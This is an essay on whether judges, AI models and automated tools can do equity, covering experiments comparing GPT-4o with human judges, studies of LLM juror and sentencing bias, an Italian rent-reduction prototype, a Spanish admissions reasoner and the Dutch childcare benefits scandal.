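The case had four versions. Half the judges read about a sympathetic defendant and half about an unsympathetic one, although the differences between the two men had no bearing on the legal question. The researchers also varied an earlier ruling on the same point, so that it supported the lower court's decision in some versions and contradicted it in others. Each judge saw only one version, so none could spot what the researchers had changed.

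In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would affect the outcome more than the defendant would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy, and did not mention the defendant's character.

Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so the precedent may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The precedent was also weak by design, and an American judge might reasonably give little weight to such a ruling from a foreign tribunal. However, Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the few experiments that directly test the law's influence on judges and found that influence "puzzlingly weak" in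 general.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that 91 students from elite US law schools, given the same case, behaved quite differently, following the precedent and ignoring the defendant's character.

### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

As with the students, the precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the sympathetic portrait did not. Posner and Saran call this formalism, meaning that the model decided by the legal rule and precedent alone, without weighing whether the result was fair.

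Posner and Saran then tried to change this with different prompts. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Anthropic's model Claude drafted from their paper and that they lightly edited, describes several of them. In one, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with these prompts in the January 2025 version of their paper and "no success" in the October revision.

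The prediction prompt is the more interesting of the two because it asked the model for a forecast rather than leniency. A good forecaster would have expected real judges to go easier on the sympathetic man. But the law professors in the 2016 survey also expected precedent to matter more. GPT-4o may have shared the experts' mistaken view of judges, which has little to do with whether it can feel anything.

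The experiment can't support the summary's claim that the model's formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. It shows only that a handful of prompts failed on GPT-4o. The formalism could equally come from the text the model learned from, or from later training that taught it to be careful with legal questions, and a developer could change either without changing the architecture.

### Whether the judges were doing equity

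Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, discussed the study in the *ABI Journal* in August 2025 and quoted Posner and Saran's two arguments in defense of the human judges. The first is that judges can depart from rules when following them would have bad moral, social or policy results, so their apparent weakness is a strength. The second is that GPT-4o decided almost the same way as the students, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

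The argument from students is hasty, because professionals are presumably better than students at most of the job, but not every difference between them has to be an improvement. Long experience could also teach a judge to follow sympathies and to write opinions that do not show them.

Nothing in the experiment's design made the law produce a bad result for one defendant but not the other, because the two men were in the same position in every way that mattered legally. Aristotle's test requires a fact that takes the case outside the rule's purpose. For example, an officer accused of driving villagers from their homes might turn out to have been moving them out of the path of shelling, which would change what he did. A defendant's likeability doesn't change what he did, and no judge in the experiment wrote that it did.

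The unsympathetic defendant has a complaint here too. If he was more likely to lose than a sympathetic defendant would have been for the same conduct under the same law, he lost partly because of who he was. Spamann and Klöhn describe the effect of sympathy as bias, without qualification. Judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about litigants, as Wistrich and colleagues point out in *Heart Versus Head* (2015). Volokh cites their experiments in arguing against empathetic judging.

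In the judges' defence, a weak precedent may leave a question of law open, and judges then have to draw on their own sense of justice. Some may have thought that a decent man did not deserve what awaited him, and reversed because their only other option was to uphold the decision. That would be closer to mercy than to equity, though, and judges usually show mercy when they decide a sentence. The judges would also have kept this reason to themselves, which is what Selden feared when he compared equity to a measure based on the Chancellor's foot.

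So we cannot determine from the experiment whether GPT-4o lacks equity, because there may have been nothing in the case for equity to correct. If so, the students and the model were right to follow the precedent for both men.

Norton's description of her own work also makes GPT-4o's behaviour look less peculiar, because a judge who sees and regrets the sympathetic facts but still rules against the party has decided much as GPT-4o did. Bankruptcy judges, she says, have limited power to "do equity", and she uses it when she can. Where higher authority binds her, as it does on the discharge of student loans, she will "hold my nose" and apply the law. She may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the appeal court to reconsider its approach. She often warns the lawyers early that the law may produce an outcome they will regret and suggests that they settle. An experiment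 that records only whether a judge upheld a decision would not capture any of this.

A better test would include a power like the one Norton mentions. GPT-4o was given a statute and a precedent, but nothing that authorised an exception. If the file had contained a hardship clause, even a strict formalist would have had to weigh how harsh the result was, because the clause would have made that part of the law. A model might apply such a clause well, or it might refuse every request as unproven. The war crimes appeal does not show which, although most people who ask an agency for an exception rely on a provision of roughly this kind.

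### A car accident and two states' laws

In Spamann's second experiment on judges, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. The case raised a question of choice of law: when an accident has links to two states whose laws differ, a court must decide which state's law applies. Some states use a rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened, while others use a standard, under which the court weighs the connections and applies the law of the state most closely concerned. The researchers varied what the law required, whether it took the form of a rule or a standard, and which side the judges were likely to sympathise with.

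They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. They found no evidence that sympathy had any effect.

Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 and other models on this problem in their second study, *Silicon Formalism*. The University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, reports that the models applied the governing law with complete consistency and no mistakes. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

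Posner presents this as the same pattern again, which is true of the models, but the judges behaved rather differently in the two cases. In the war crimes case, they departed from the law in a direction that someone could call humane. In the accident case, they departed from it without favouring the sympathetic party, as far as a sample of 61 judges can show, and a departure caused by misreading which state the crash happened in is a mistake rather than an act of equity. Some departures may still have been defensible, because a standard leaves room for judgment and two careful people can weigh the same connections differently, but a count of departures does not separate these from mistakes.

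The two experiments together make it less certain that sympathy generally influences judges. The effect was large in one study of 31 people and absent in another of 61. War crimes probably arouse stronger feelings than a car crash, and that may fully explain the difference, but the first result could also be partly due to chance.

The models' clean record does not show that they have mastered legal work, because choosing between two states' laws, with the materials supplied, is a narrow task. A commercial benchmark, micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, tests much broader work by giving models long legal matters and marking their answers against detailed criteria. In its original round, the two best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026 or shortly before, scored just over 50 per cent, and no model met every criterion on any matter.

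### Models that do react to the defendant

If formalism were a fixed trait of language models, it should appear wherever they judge people. Several later studies suggest otherwise.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) presents JuryBench, which is built from 500 disputed criminal cases under US law. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a practising lawyer checked them. Twenty models played jurors, each with an assigned background and political outlook, and chose a verdict from a list of charges. They did this once without a statement from the defendant and once after reading one of about fifteen sentences, in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse, or combined these. A legal expert had scored the severity of each charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15, and Wu used the difference between the two verdicts' scores to measure whether the statement had helped.

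The statement left between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model related to the one in the war crimes study, changed its verdicts least often. When verdicts did change, they often became harsher. Fifteen of the twenty models were harsher on average after reading the statement, and only five were more lenient. Gemini 3 Flash made 15 per cent of its verdicts more lenient and 5 per cent harsher, while Claude Opus 4.6 made 8 per cent more lenient and 14 per cent harsher. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission, and others found the defendant less believable when the account was emotional or inconsistent.

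The most reliable influence on the verdict was how closely the juror and defendant resembled each other. Wu multiplied a score for the juror's politics by a score for which political side the defendant's background would appeal to. In most models, a closer match went with a milder verdict, and the effect was especially strong in GPT-5.5. One simulated juror explained that "as a mother" she felt deep compassion for a defendant who had feared for her baby. Bloom attributes this kind of partiality to human empathy, and here a model produced it when asked to play a juror.

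The models were playing juror characters, so one that portrays a conservative shopkeeper as hard on a liberal defendant may be describing how it thinks such people behave. It might judge differently in its own voice. Models also give varying answers to an unchanged prompt, so some of the changes in verdicts are probably noise, particularly for a model like GPT-5.5, which softened about 9 per cent of verdicts and hardened about the same share.

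Some of the statements also contained facts that any court should weigh. In one case, a defendant who had failed to report a murder weapon said she was protecting her family from retaliation, and a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict from guilty to not guilty. That looks more like equity than anything in the war crimes experiment, because her fear bears on what she did and why. JuryBench counts this change together with verdicts that changed because a juror identified with the defendant.

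In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for the virtuous victim effect, psychologists' finding that people rate someone as more moral after learning that she has been wronged. In Liu's scenario, a student named Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, but all five models rated her character higher when the classmate broke the iPad, by between 0.5 and 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. The difference in human ratings was 0.5 points. Each result averages only about ten runs, and rating someone's character is very different from deciding a case. The results do show that a person's misfortune affects the models' answers when the question leaves room for it.

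Sentencing leaves judges a lot of discretion. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and asked 16 models for a sentence. They excluded crimes where the detail could be legally relevant, such as occupation in a bribery case. The sentences still changed with the details, and demographic details produced the most pronounced bias. Newer models were not significantly fairer than older ones.

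Models can also differ sharply on identical facts. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five systems would advise breaking a contract when a better offer came along and the other party could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. The systems were advising a client rather than deciding a case, but the difference makes it risky to generalise about how "AI" judges from one developer's model.

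Most of these findings may reflect how far the law settles the answer in each task. Models answer a fairly definite legal question correctly whatever the defendant's story, with little difference between versions, but other features of the text influence them when the task calls for a number, a rating or a verdict on disputed facts. People probably differ between tasks in the same way. This explanation is a guess, because the studies used different models as well as different tasks, and nobody appears to have given the same models both kinds of task. The newest models in JuryBench date from spring 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the sympathy experiment on later models.

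JuryBench shows problems with two ways of trying to make an automated judge more humane. Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy had no effect. Giving a model a juror's life story and loyalties produced something like sympathy, but only for defendants who resembled that juror. Claimants would be better served by a model that could distinguish a woman who feared for her family from one who merely wrote movingly, and neither kind of prompt is aimed at that.

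### Stated reasons and real ones

In his lecture, Posner named three obstacles to replacing human judges. The first is that AI systems cannot reliably explain their own reasoning, a doubt Tasioulas shares. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who objects to judgment by correlation, goes further and considers an AI judge undesirable in principle, however far computer science advances.

In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o's stated reasons matched its behaviour better than the human judges' reasons matched theirs. The judges wrote about precedent, which had no detectable influence on them, and did not mention the defendant's character, which did influence them. GPT-4o reversed its decision when the precedent was reversed, and it dismissed the defendant's character when asked about it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could fairly reply that responding to the text of a precedent is not the same as accepting it as a reason. Four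 versions of one case are also a small sample for judging whether anyone's stated reasons are honest. But a litigant who wants to know what argument would change the outcome would have learned more from the model.

Posner's second obstacle is that judges work inside an institution, where they respond to higher and lower courts, other jurisdictions, and political and social pressures. He thinks this would be hard to reproduce artificially. The institution matters for equity because exceptions often enter the law when one judge departs from the usual reading of a rule, another refuses to, and a higher court chooses between them. If every court consulted the same model and the model never departed from the usual reading, appeal courts would have fewer such disagreements to resolve and might not notice that a rule had gone wrong.

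He calls the third the "paradox of the official story". Judges justify their decisions publicly in formal terms, whatever their private reasons, and a model trained on their opinions learns those justifications. If judges make humane exceptions but write as though the rule required them, the exceptions will hardly appear in the record. This could explain the formalism of GPT-4o and of students who have spent three years reading the same opinions. It is probably not the whole explanation, because models also learn from a century of scholarship arguing that judges do not decide as they claim, and Chancery's reports contain many exceptions that judges defended openly.

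Posner expects judges to use AI behind the scenes without always admitting it, and he finds continued human involvement reassuring, above all in close cases. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he wants a person to decide when a case is effectively a coin toss, so that others can dispute the result. Like Tasioulas, he wants somebody to be answerable for the decision. The comparison to a coin toss also implies that in the closest cases the human may have no better reason than the machine.

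### An AI arbitrator

Posner thinks AI may gain ground first in private dispute resolution, where it has already begun to. The American Arbitration Association, which arranges private settlement of commercial and other disputes, has developed an AI arbitrator on OpenAI's models. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that it handles disputes that can be settled on documents alone. The system takes both sides through the dispute and drafts a decision on who should win and why. As chief justice of Michigan, Bridget McCormack, who now leads the association, reviewed complaints that lower judges had overlooked evidence or failed to rule on an issue. She hopes that a system with unlimited time will rule on every issue and confirm with each side that it has understood the facts.

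Asking the parties to correct a summary before anyone decides could do more for equity than any attempt at a sympathetic tone, because it lets them point out a fact that the decision-maker missed or misread. An overworked human arbitrator may well skip that step. The restriction to documents works against equity, because a party who does not realise that a detail matters will leave it out of the papers, and there is no hearing where a witness might happen to mention it.

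A human arbitrator can check the system's draft before it binds anyone, but how much protection this gives depends on what the arbitrator reads. An arbitrator who sees only a polished draft can catch a faulty argument but not a missing fact, and Posner observes that AI opinions are already hard to distinguish from human ones. The arbitrator would have to go back to the parties' own documents to notice that a rule gives a bad result in this case, and the service's low cost depends on arbitrators doing little of that.

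## An Italian tool for setting fair rents after the pandemic

In 2020 the Italian government closed restaurants, gyms and many shops to slow the spread of Covid-19. Their leases still required the full rent, and many tenants asked a court to reduce it. A judge who agreed that the full rent had become unfair still had to decide what a fair rent would be. Kant raised this difficulty with his example of the servant's wages. *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes software that suggests a fair rent.

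### Why a court might reduce a rent

Article 1467 of the Italian Civil Code lets a party to a long-running contract ask a court to end it if extraordinary and unforeseeable events make that party's obligations excessively burdensome. The other party can prevent this by offering fairer terms. This does little for a restaurant owner who hopes to reopen in the same place, because ending the lease means leaving, and only the landlord can offer new terms.

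Several courts therefore looked for a way to reduce the rent and keep the lease. Some reasoned that the landlord had provided only part of what the tenant was paying for. Others reasoned that the duty to perform contracts in good faith implies a duty to renegotiate when circumstances change. Both approaches resemble Aristotle's method, since the judge supplies a term the parties would presumably have agreed on if they had thought of a lockdown.

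In a much-discussed order of 27 August 2020, the Rome court reduced a restaurant's rent by 40 per cent for April and May 2020 and by 20 per cent from June 2020 to March 2021. The tenant paid €96,000 a year under a lease signed in 2017, according to the text published by Giappichelli, a legal publisher. Verdicchio (2026), in *Sopravvenienze e potere giudiziale di riduzione del canone locatizio*, remarks that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary. The legal scholar P. Gallo would have tied the reduction to the fall in the tenant's turnover. Verdicchio objects that landlords would then have to share the losses of any business doing badly for ordinary reasons.

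For gyms, swimming pools and other sports facilities, parliament itself set the rent reduction. It presumed that 50 per cent was fair for March to July 2020, unless the landlord or tenant proved that a different amount was right.

For everyone else, it was unclear whether judges had this power. Parton and colleagues cite Rome court decisions on both sides. Gorini (2022), in *Pandemia e locazioni commerciali*, accepted that good faith could require the parties to renegotiate, but not that a judge could rewrite the lease if they failed to agree.

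### How the prototype works

The software is called A.I.A.Co., short for "Artificial Intelligence for contract law Against Covid-19". It takes facts about a lease and returns a percentage by which to reduce the rent. The lawyers on the team chose 25 facts by studying published rulings and consulting a few judges. These include the monthly rent, the tenant's type of business, how much of the landlord's income comes from the rent, how far and for how long the tenant's income fell, and what state support the tenant received.

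Parton and colleagues' prototype learned its percentages from invented cases, so their remark that it takes account of similar rulings by other judges is misleading. The team generated 600 imaginary leases, wrote each one up as a short court document, and sent them to 30 judges, who could refuse a reduction or order one of between 5 and 100 per cent. The judges returned 557 answers. In one case, a tenant called Marco Rossi manages sports facilities in Bari and pays €5,600 a month in rent. His income fell by 85 per cent for nine months, and he received no income support but did get a tax credit worth 60 per cent of the rent.

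The team trained several statistical models on these answers and preferred a random forest, which uses many series of yes-or-no questions to sort past cases into groups, then averages the results of the groups that a new case falls into. On cases held back from training, its suggestion differed from the judge's answer by about 11 percentage points on average, a large error when the average suggestion is about 18 per cent. On Rossi's rent, an error of that size would be roughly €600 a month.

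Some of the error may come from disagreement between judges, but the team seems to have sent each case to only one judge, so there is no way to tell how much. Sending fifty of the cases to two judges each would have let the team measure this inconsistency, which it hopes to reduce.

A simple linear formula, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the results, did about as well as the random forest. This may be because the judges read only the listed facts. The model therefore could not learn from their answers how a judge responds to a fact that nobody thought to list.

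The tool also uses a method called SHAP to show how far each fact moved its suggestion above or below the average. The size of the tenant's loss, the amount of state support and the monthly rent together accounted for more than 71 per cent of the influence on the suggestions. The team also tried showing people how the suggestion would change if one of the most influential facts were different. This would help a tenant decide which facts are worth disputing.

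### The Milan tables

Italian judges were already using numbers to guide awards for harm that has no market price. An observatory at the Court of Milan draws up tables of compensation for non-financial harm, such as suffering and lasting disability after an injury, and courts throughout Italy have used them. The starting amount depends mainly on the severity of the disability and the victim's age. A judge can adjust it for a particular victim but has to justify the adjustment.

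Parton and colleagues want judges to treat A.I.A.Co. in the same way. A judge could adopt the suggested percentage, change it or ignore it, but would have to give the parties reasons in every case, including when adopting it.

The comparison with injury tables is a little generous to the software. A lawyer can look up an amount in a table, see which facts it depends on and argue that it is too low. The result of a random forest of 100 decision trees is much harder to challenge, even though the team planned to publish all its code. The SHAP breakdown shows which facts affected the figure, but not whether they should have. Injuries also happen every year, so lawyers can learn where the tables go wrong and revise them. They won't have new closure cases to learn from if, as one hopes, the closure never happens again.

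### An invented example

In an invented example, five restaurant owners each lost about 80 per cent of their income during the closure, and courts reduced their rents by 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 per cent. A sixth owner, Carla, lost the same share of her income and pays €4,000 a month in rent. A tool that averages the earlier reductions suggests 25 per cent for her, which would lower her rent to €3,000.

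But during the closure, Carla's landlord asked to store furniture in half of her premises, and she let him do it for free. None of the five earlier cases involved such an arrangement. Those tenants could at least keep their equipment in the whole of the premises, which Verdicchio counts as a limited but real use of a closed business, while Carla could use only half. One fair solution would be for her to pay the reduced rent on that half, which is €1,500, or 62.5 per cent less than her full rent. The tool has no field for the furniture, so it suggests a 25 per cent reduction whether or not the landlord used the space.

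A shared figure would still do some good. If the first five tenants differed only in which judge they got, the gap between 15 and 35 per cent, worth €800 a month on Carla's rent, is the kind of inconsistency Selden complained about. A known figure also helps people who never go to court, because a landlord and tenant who both expect about 25 per cent can settle on it.

The gap may have had a reason, though. Suppose the landlord of the tenant who got 35 per cent ignored all her letters, and the judge set a higher figure to penalise his bad faith. Without her case, the average would be 22.5 per cent, so his behaviour adds 2.5 points to every later suggestion, including those for landlords who negotiated honestly. The next tenant with an obstructive landlord gets a suggestion of 25 per cent rather than 35.

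This would get worse if the tool learned from rulings that it had influenced. If judges accepted 25 per cent, the record would fill with rulings of 25 per cent, and the figure would appear to have more support. The reduced rent, which started as an exception to the lease, would become the normal rent for a closed restaurant, and Carla would have to ask for an exception to that. Exceptions became rules in Chancery too, but a later lawyer could argue that the reason behind a precedent did not apply. That argument isn't available against a percentage in a training set, because no reason is recorded with it. The prototype avoids this problem because it learned from a single batch of answers, but the team planned a later version that would learn from court records.

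A referee of the paper raised a related objection, that prediction seems the wrong method for inherently exceptional situations. Parton and colleagues answer that the tool doesn't predict exceptional events but only suggests fair terms after one has happened. They leave the contradiction for future research. Their answer is partly right. The pandemic was exceptional compared with what the leases had provided for, but it affected many tenants in much the same way, so past cases are a decent guide for them. Carla's case is exceptional even among pandemic cases, so the referee's objection holds for her.

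### Anchoring and the judge's corrections

Carla's judge can depart from 25 per cent, but having seen the number may limit how far she goes. Psychologists call this anchoring. Estimates tend to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even when it is a poor guide. A judge who starts at 25 per cent and adds something for the furniture might stop at 35 and feel she has been generous. If she had started from what Carla could use, she might have reached 62.5. Requiring her to give reasons does not solve this, because the furniture is an equally good reason for either figure.

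Even without software, judges have anchors, such as the reduction a tenant asks for and the 50 per cent reduction that parliament set for gyms. A suggestion from a neutral source may well be a better anchor than a number chosen by one of the parties.

Parton and colleagues did not test for anchoring, but doing so would be fairly easy. The 30 judges answered without seeing any suggestion. The team could give other judges the same cases with a suggestion deliberately set ten points too high, and see how far the answers moved.

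Instead, the team surveyed 138 people with a legal background, including judges, lawyers, scholars and students. They read an invented case with the tool's suggestion and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Every group's average was at least 3, and the judges became markedly more confident after seeing the SHAP breakdown. This added confidence helps only if the suggestion is right. In Carla's case, a convincing explanation of the 25 per cent would make her judge less likely to question it.

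The paper's most ambitious claim is that a judge and a machine working together overcome the limits of both. The division of labour is sensible in principle. The software gives judges a common starting point, which they otherwise lack, and the judge notices facts and social changes that the software cannot. Parton and colleagues add that keeping a judge involved avoids the EU's rules on fully automated decisions. But the combination works only if judges depart from the suggestion in the right cases. They add nothing if they always accept it, and they bring back the inconsistency if they depart from it on a whim. No judge in the project decided cases both with and without the tool, so the claim is untested. The records of judges who override pretrial risk scores are better evidence.

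### A Spanish program that leaves the choice open

In *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act using s(LAW)*, Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) took a different approach to the rules for admitting pupils to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. They wrote the fixed conditions by hand as logical rules, rather than having their program, s(LAW), learn from past decisions. In their simplified version, a child qualifies by meeting one criterion from a first list, such as a large family or a disability, and one from a second, such as a sibling at the school or a home in the same district. A child moving from a non-bilingual school into a bilingual section also needs an English certificate.

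Where the regulations leave something open, the program works out the result under each possibility and lists the assumptions behind it. In one invented example, a pupil from a large family lives outside the district and has no sibling at the school. She can get a place only if officials accept that "force majeure", an abnormal and unforeseeable event, justifies setting aside the district rule. Neither the regulations nor the program defines in advance which events qualify.

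Schools may also add their own criterion. The program accepts one that favours foreign pupils, because it promotes diversity, but rejects one that favours a particular ethnic group, which it classes as racial discrimination. Officials then choose among the lawful options.

The program supports equity by showing officials exactly which question needs their judgment, without steering them toward an answer. But it does not help them choose, so two schools could treat the same flood differently. Officials also have to notice any consideration that nobody has coded. The program suits yes-or-no decisions better than decisions about amounts. Carla's judge could use it to determine that a rent reduction was permissible, but not how large it should be. Arias and colleagues demonstrated the program on six invented pupils and had not yet modelled the points that schools use to rank applicants.

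### What became of the rent tool

Parton and colleagues built a version of A.I.A.Co. that needs someone to enter the facts. They planned another that would extract the facts from the parties' court papers, and suggested using it for divorce maintenance and compensation claims too. This might not help Carla, because the team expected from the SHAP results that the software would need to extract fewer than ten facts, and the furniture would be unlikely to be one of them. In December 2022, reviewers for the university ministry were still deciding whether the project should enter the second stage of funding. No court appears to have used the tool.

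In June 2025 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil cases, removed most of the tool's legal basis. A tenant in Turin had asked for a rent reduction of up to 50 per cent and lost, because he had not proved that the closures affected his business. The court dismissed his appeal as inadmissible but still set out the law. A tenant under an ordinary lease has no right to have a judge reduce the rent and can only seek to end the lease under Article 1467, which lets the landlord decide whether to offer fairer terms. Verdicchio finds parts of the reasoning unclear, but he shares the worry about judges redistributing losses case by case and thinks that general legislation should redistribute them instead. He praises the rule for gyms, which set a default that either side could rebut with evidence.

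A tool like A.I.A.Co. could still help landlords and tenants negotiate, or help a judge decide whether a landlord's offer is fair. For that decision, Verdicchio would look at the business's revenue during the closure, the length of the restrictions and any state aid, much the same facts the team gave its software.

Under Article 15 of a later Italian law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, only a magistrate may interpret and apply the law, evaluate facts and evidence, and issue rulings. The justice ministry must authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act applies in full. That Act has its own duties of human oversight. The judges' governing council, the CSM, lists the judge's autonomy among the guiding principles of its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025).

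A.I.A.Co. would probably satisfy Article 15, since the judge issues the ruling and can ignore the suggestion. But a judge who copied 25 per cent into Carla's ruling without thinking about the furniture might satisfy it too, because the judge would still formally have made the decision. The older duty to give reasons protects Carla better, because she would have grounds for an appeal if she brought up the furniture and the ruling did not mention it.

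## The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim an allowance towards the cost. For about ten years, the benefits office of the Tax and Customs Administration made parents repay a whole year's allowance, and sometimes several years' worth, because a signature was missing or they could not prove they had paid a small part of the bill. One demand was for more than €34,000. The largest demands generally went to the poorest families, because the allowance is higher for parents who earn less.

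The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) examined what ministers and senior officials knew. Its broader inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) treats the affair as a case in which automation removed officials' readiness to forgive honest mistakes. Software contributed, because a risk model selected applications for checking. But the benefits office had also chosen to read the statute as all or nothing, and officials and judges kept to that reading for years after its effects on families were known.

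### One family's allowance for 2013

Parents received the allowance in advance and used it to pay the childcare provider. It was not meant to cover the full bill, so they had to add a personal contribution. The office could later ask for proof that they had paid everything. In the early years, its computer system was so poor that the office sometimes asked for this proof five years later.

In 2013 one family's childcare cost €11,891. The parents could prove they had paid all but €115.44, just under 1 per cent of the bill, but the office set their allowance for the whole year at zero.

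Suppose the allowance covered 80 per cent of a family's costs. These parents would have received €9,512.80 for the full bill, or €9,420.45 for only the payments they could prove. An office that paid only for proven costs would have asked them to repay the €92.35 difference. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owed the whole €9,512.80, about a hundred times as much.

The case reached the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, in October 2018. According to an MP's later question to the government in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the office promised at the hearing to look at the bank statements again, and the judge thought two weeks would be enough. The office then stuck to its refusal, citing the €115 gap. In April 2019 the court ruled for the family, and Nextens, a Dutch publisher for tax professionals, reported that the office had to pay the allowance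 for both 2013 and 2014 after all.

The court kept the rule in reaching this result. The parents had paid every month on receipt of an invoice, and the judges held that the gap was too small for the office to claim that the costs were unpaid. A family with a larger gap still lost its whole allowance. Earlier that month, the legal scholar M. Scheltema had described such a case, with simplified figures, in a lecture attended by members of the court. In the example, a parent receives €10,000, owes a personal contribution of €1,300, and can prove paying only €1,000 of it. The office reclaims all €10,000 because of the missing €300. If the office instead cut the allowance in proportion to the proven costs, the parent would repay about €265.

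Scheltema pointed out that the allowance had fully achieved its purpose, because the children had been at the childcare centre. Aristotle's judge would similarly have asked what the legislator would have said about this family. It is hard to imagine a legislator saying that the purpose of a childcare allowance required them to pay back €10,000.

### Where the all-or-nothing rule came from

The childcare allowance falls under the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, which took effect in 2005 and also covers three other benefits. While the government was preparing the bill, the advisory department of the Council of State, which both advises on bills and decides cases, recommended a hardship clause. The cabinet refused. According to the 2020 House of Representatives inquiry, the cabinet argued that with so many payments to make, the benefits office should work like a machine, and exceptions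 would jam it. MPs considered adding a clause themselves but did not pursue it.

Even without that clause, the Act did not explicitly require an all-or-nothing approach. Parents had to be able to prove their costs, and Section 26 made them repay the whole of any sum that the office reclaimed, but it did not specify how large that sum must be. In 2009 the office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid the personal contribution. He replied that this strict reading was only "arguable", and that the office could set a lower allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits.

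The office chose the strict reading because it believed the parents were committing fraud. It defended that reading in court and won, then treated the rulings as proof that it had no choice. It also applied the rule to administrative errors. In a 2011 case, a parent lost her entitlement because her agreement with the childminder did not state the hourly rate, the number of hours or the duration.

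The rulings also constrained politicians who wanted to be lenient. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible, wanted parents in one fraud case to pay only the contributions they had missed. That December the Council of State upheld full repayment. His officials told him the law no longer allowed anything else, and he gave way. His successor supported a proposal to reclaim only the missing contributions, but the social affairs ministry did not want to change the law and he dropped the matter.

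The office defended its strictness in court. It argued that if parents who overstated their costs lost only the excess, they could gamble on nobody checking, because getting caught would cost them nothing. It also opposed a tolerance, such as accepting proof of 95 per cent of the costs, because any percentage would be arbitrary and parents would adapt to it. These are reasonable points about people who cheat. But the office could impose penalties on top of reclaiming the money, so it could have fined the parents who lied and asked the others to repay only what they owed. Instead, parents had to repay the same amount whether they had made an error of judgement or committed a crime, a distinction Aristotle thought important.

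### How the office chose whom to check

In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Weekers responded by promising more checks before payment. A computer system introduced in 2011 made these checks possible. Its risk model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators to pick out suspect ones. Officials then checked the suspect applications by hand and could ask applicants for more documents.

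The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality, through an indicator for Dutch citizenship, from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It judged this improper and discriminatory. The House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry found wider faults in how the government selected people for checks in social security and benefits. Some groups were more likely to come under suspicion, and agencies passed on unsubstantiated risk scores.

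Selection of this kind is unfair to a foreign parent even if the check finds nothing wrong, because she waits longer for her money and has to produce papers that her Dutch neighbour does not. The model affected which families suffered, but it did not set anyone's allowance at zero. Under the all-or-nothing rule, families with a small gap in their records would have lost a whole year's allowance even if they had been chosen by lottery. If the office had reclaimed only the unproven part, a discriminatory check would still have been an insult and a nuisance, but it would rarely have ruined anyone.

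Many families came under suspicion without any computer model. From 2013 an anti-fraud team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, investigated childcare organisations. The benefits office then stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used a suspected organisation, before investigating them individually. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this. In the CAF 11 case, parents faced the same treatment even though investigators concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the organisation.

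### What the officials did

Parents who could not repay could normally ask for a plan that fitted their income. Their payments ended after two years, though for another three years the office could deduct what they still owed from their benefits and tax rebates. The office refused such a plan to anyone whose debt it thought was probably due to "malice or gross negligence". Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which on a debt of €34,566 comes to €1,440 a month. If they failed to pay, the office could seize their car or force the sale of their home, and they might not get debt counselling.

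Between 2012 and 2019 the office attached this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later random check found that, by present-day criteria, the label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents the grounds. One common reason for the label was that a parent had reported the end of childcare late.

In February 2016 an official memo proposed applying the label automatically to every parent who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare allowance. The aim was to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. Judging malice requires considering what a person knew and intended, but the proposed rule was based only on the amount to be repaid. The 2020 inquiry could not establish whether anyone acted on the proposal.

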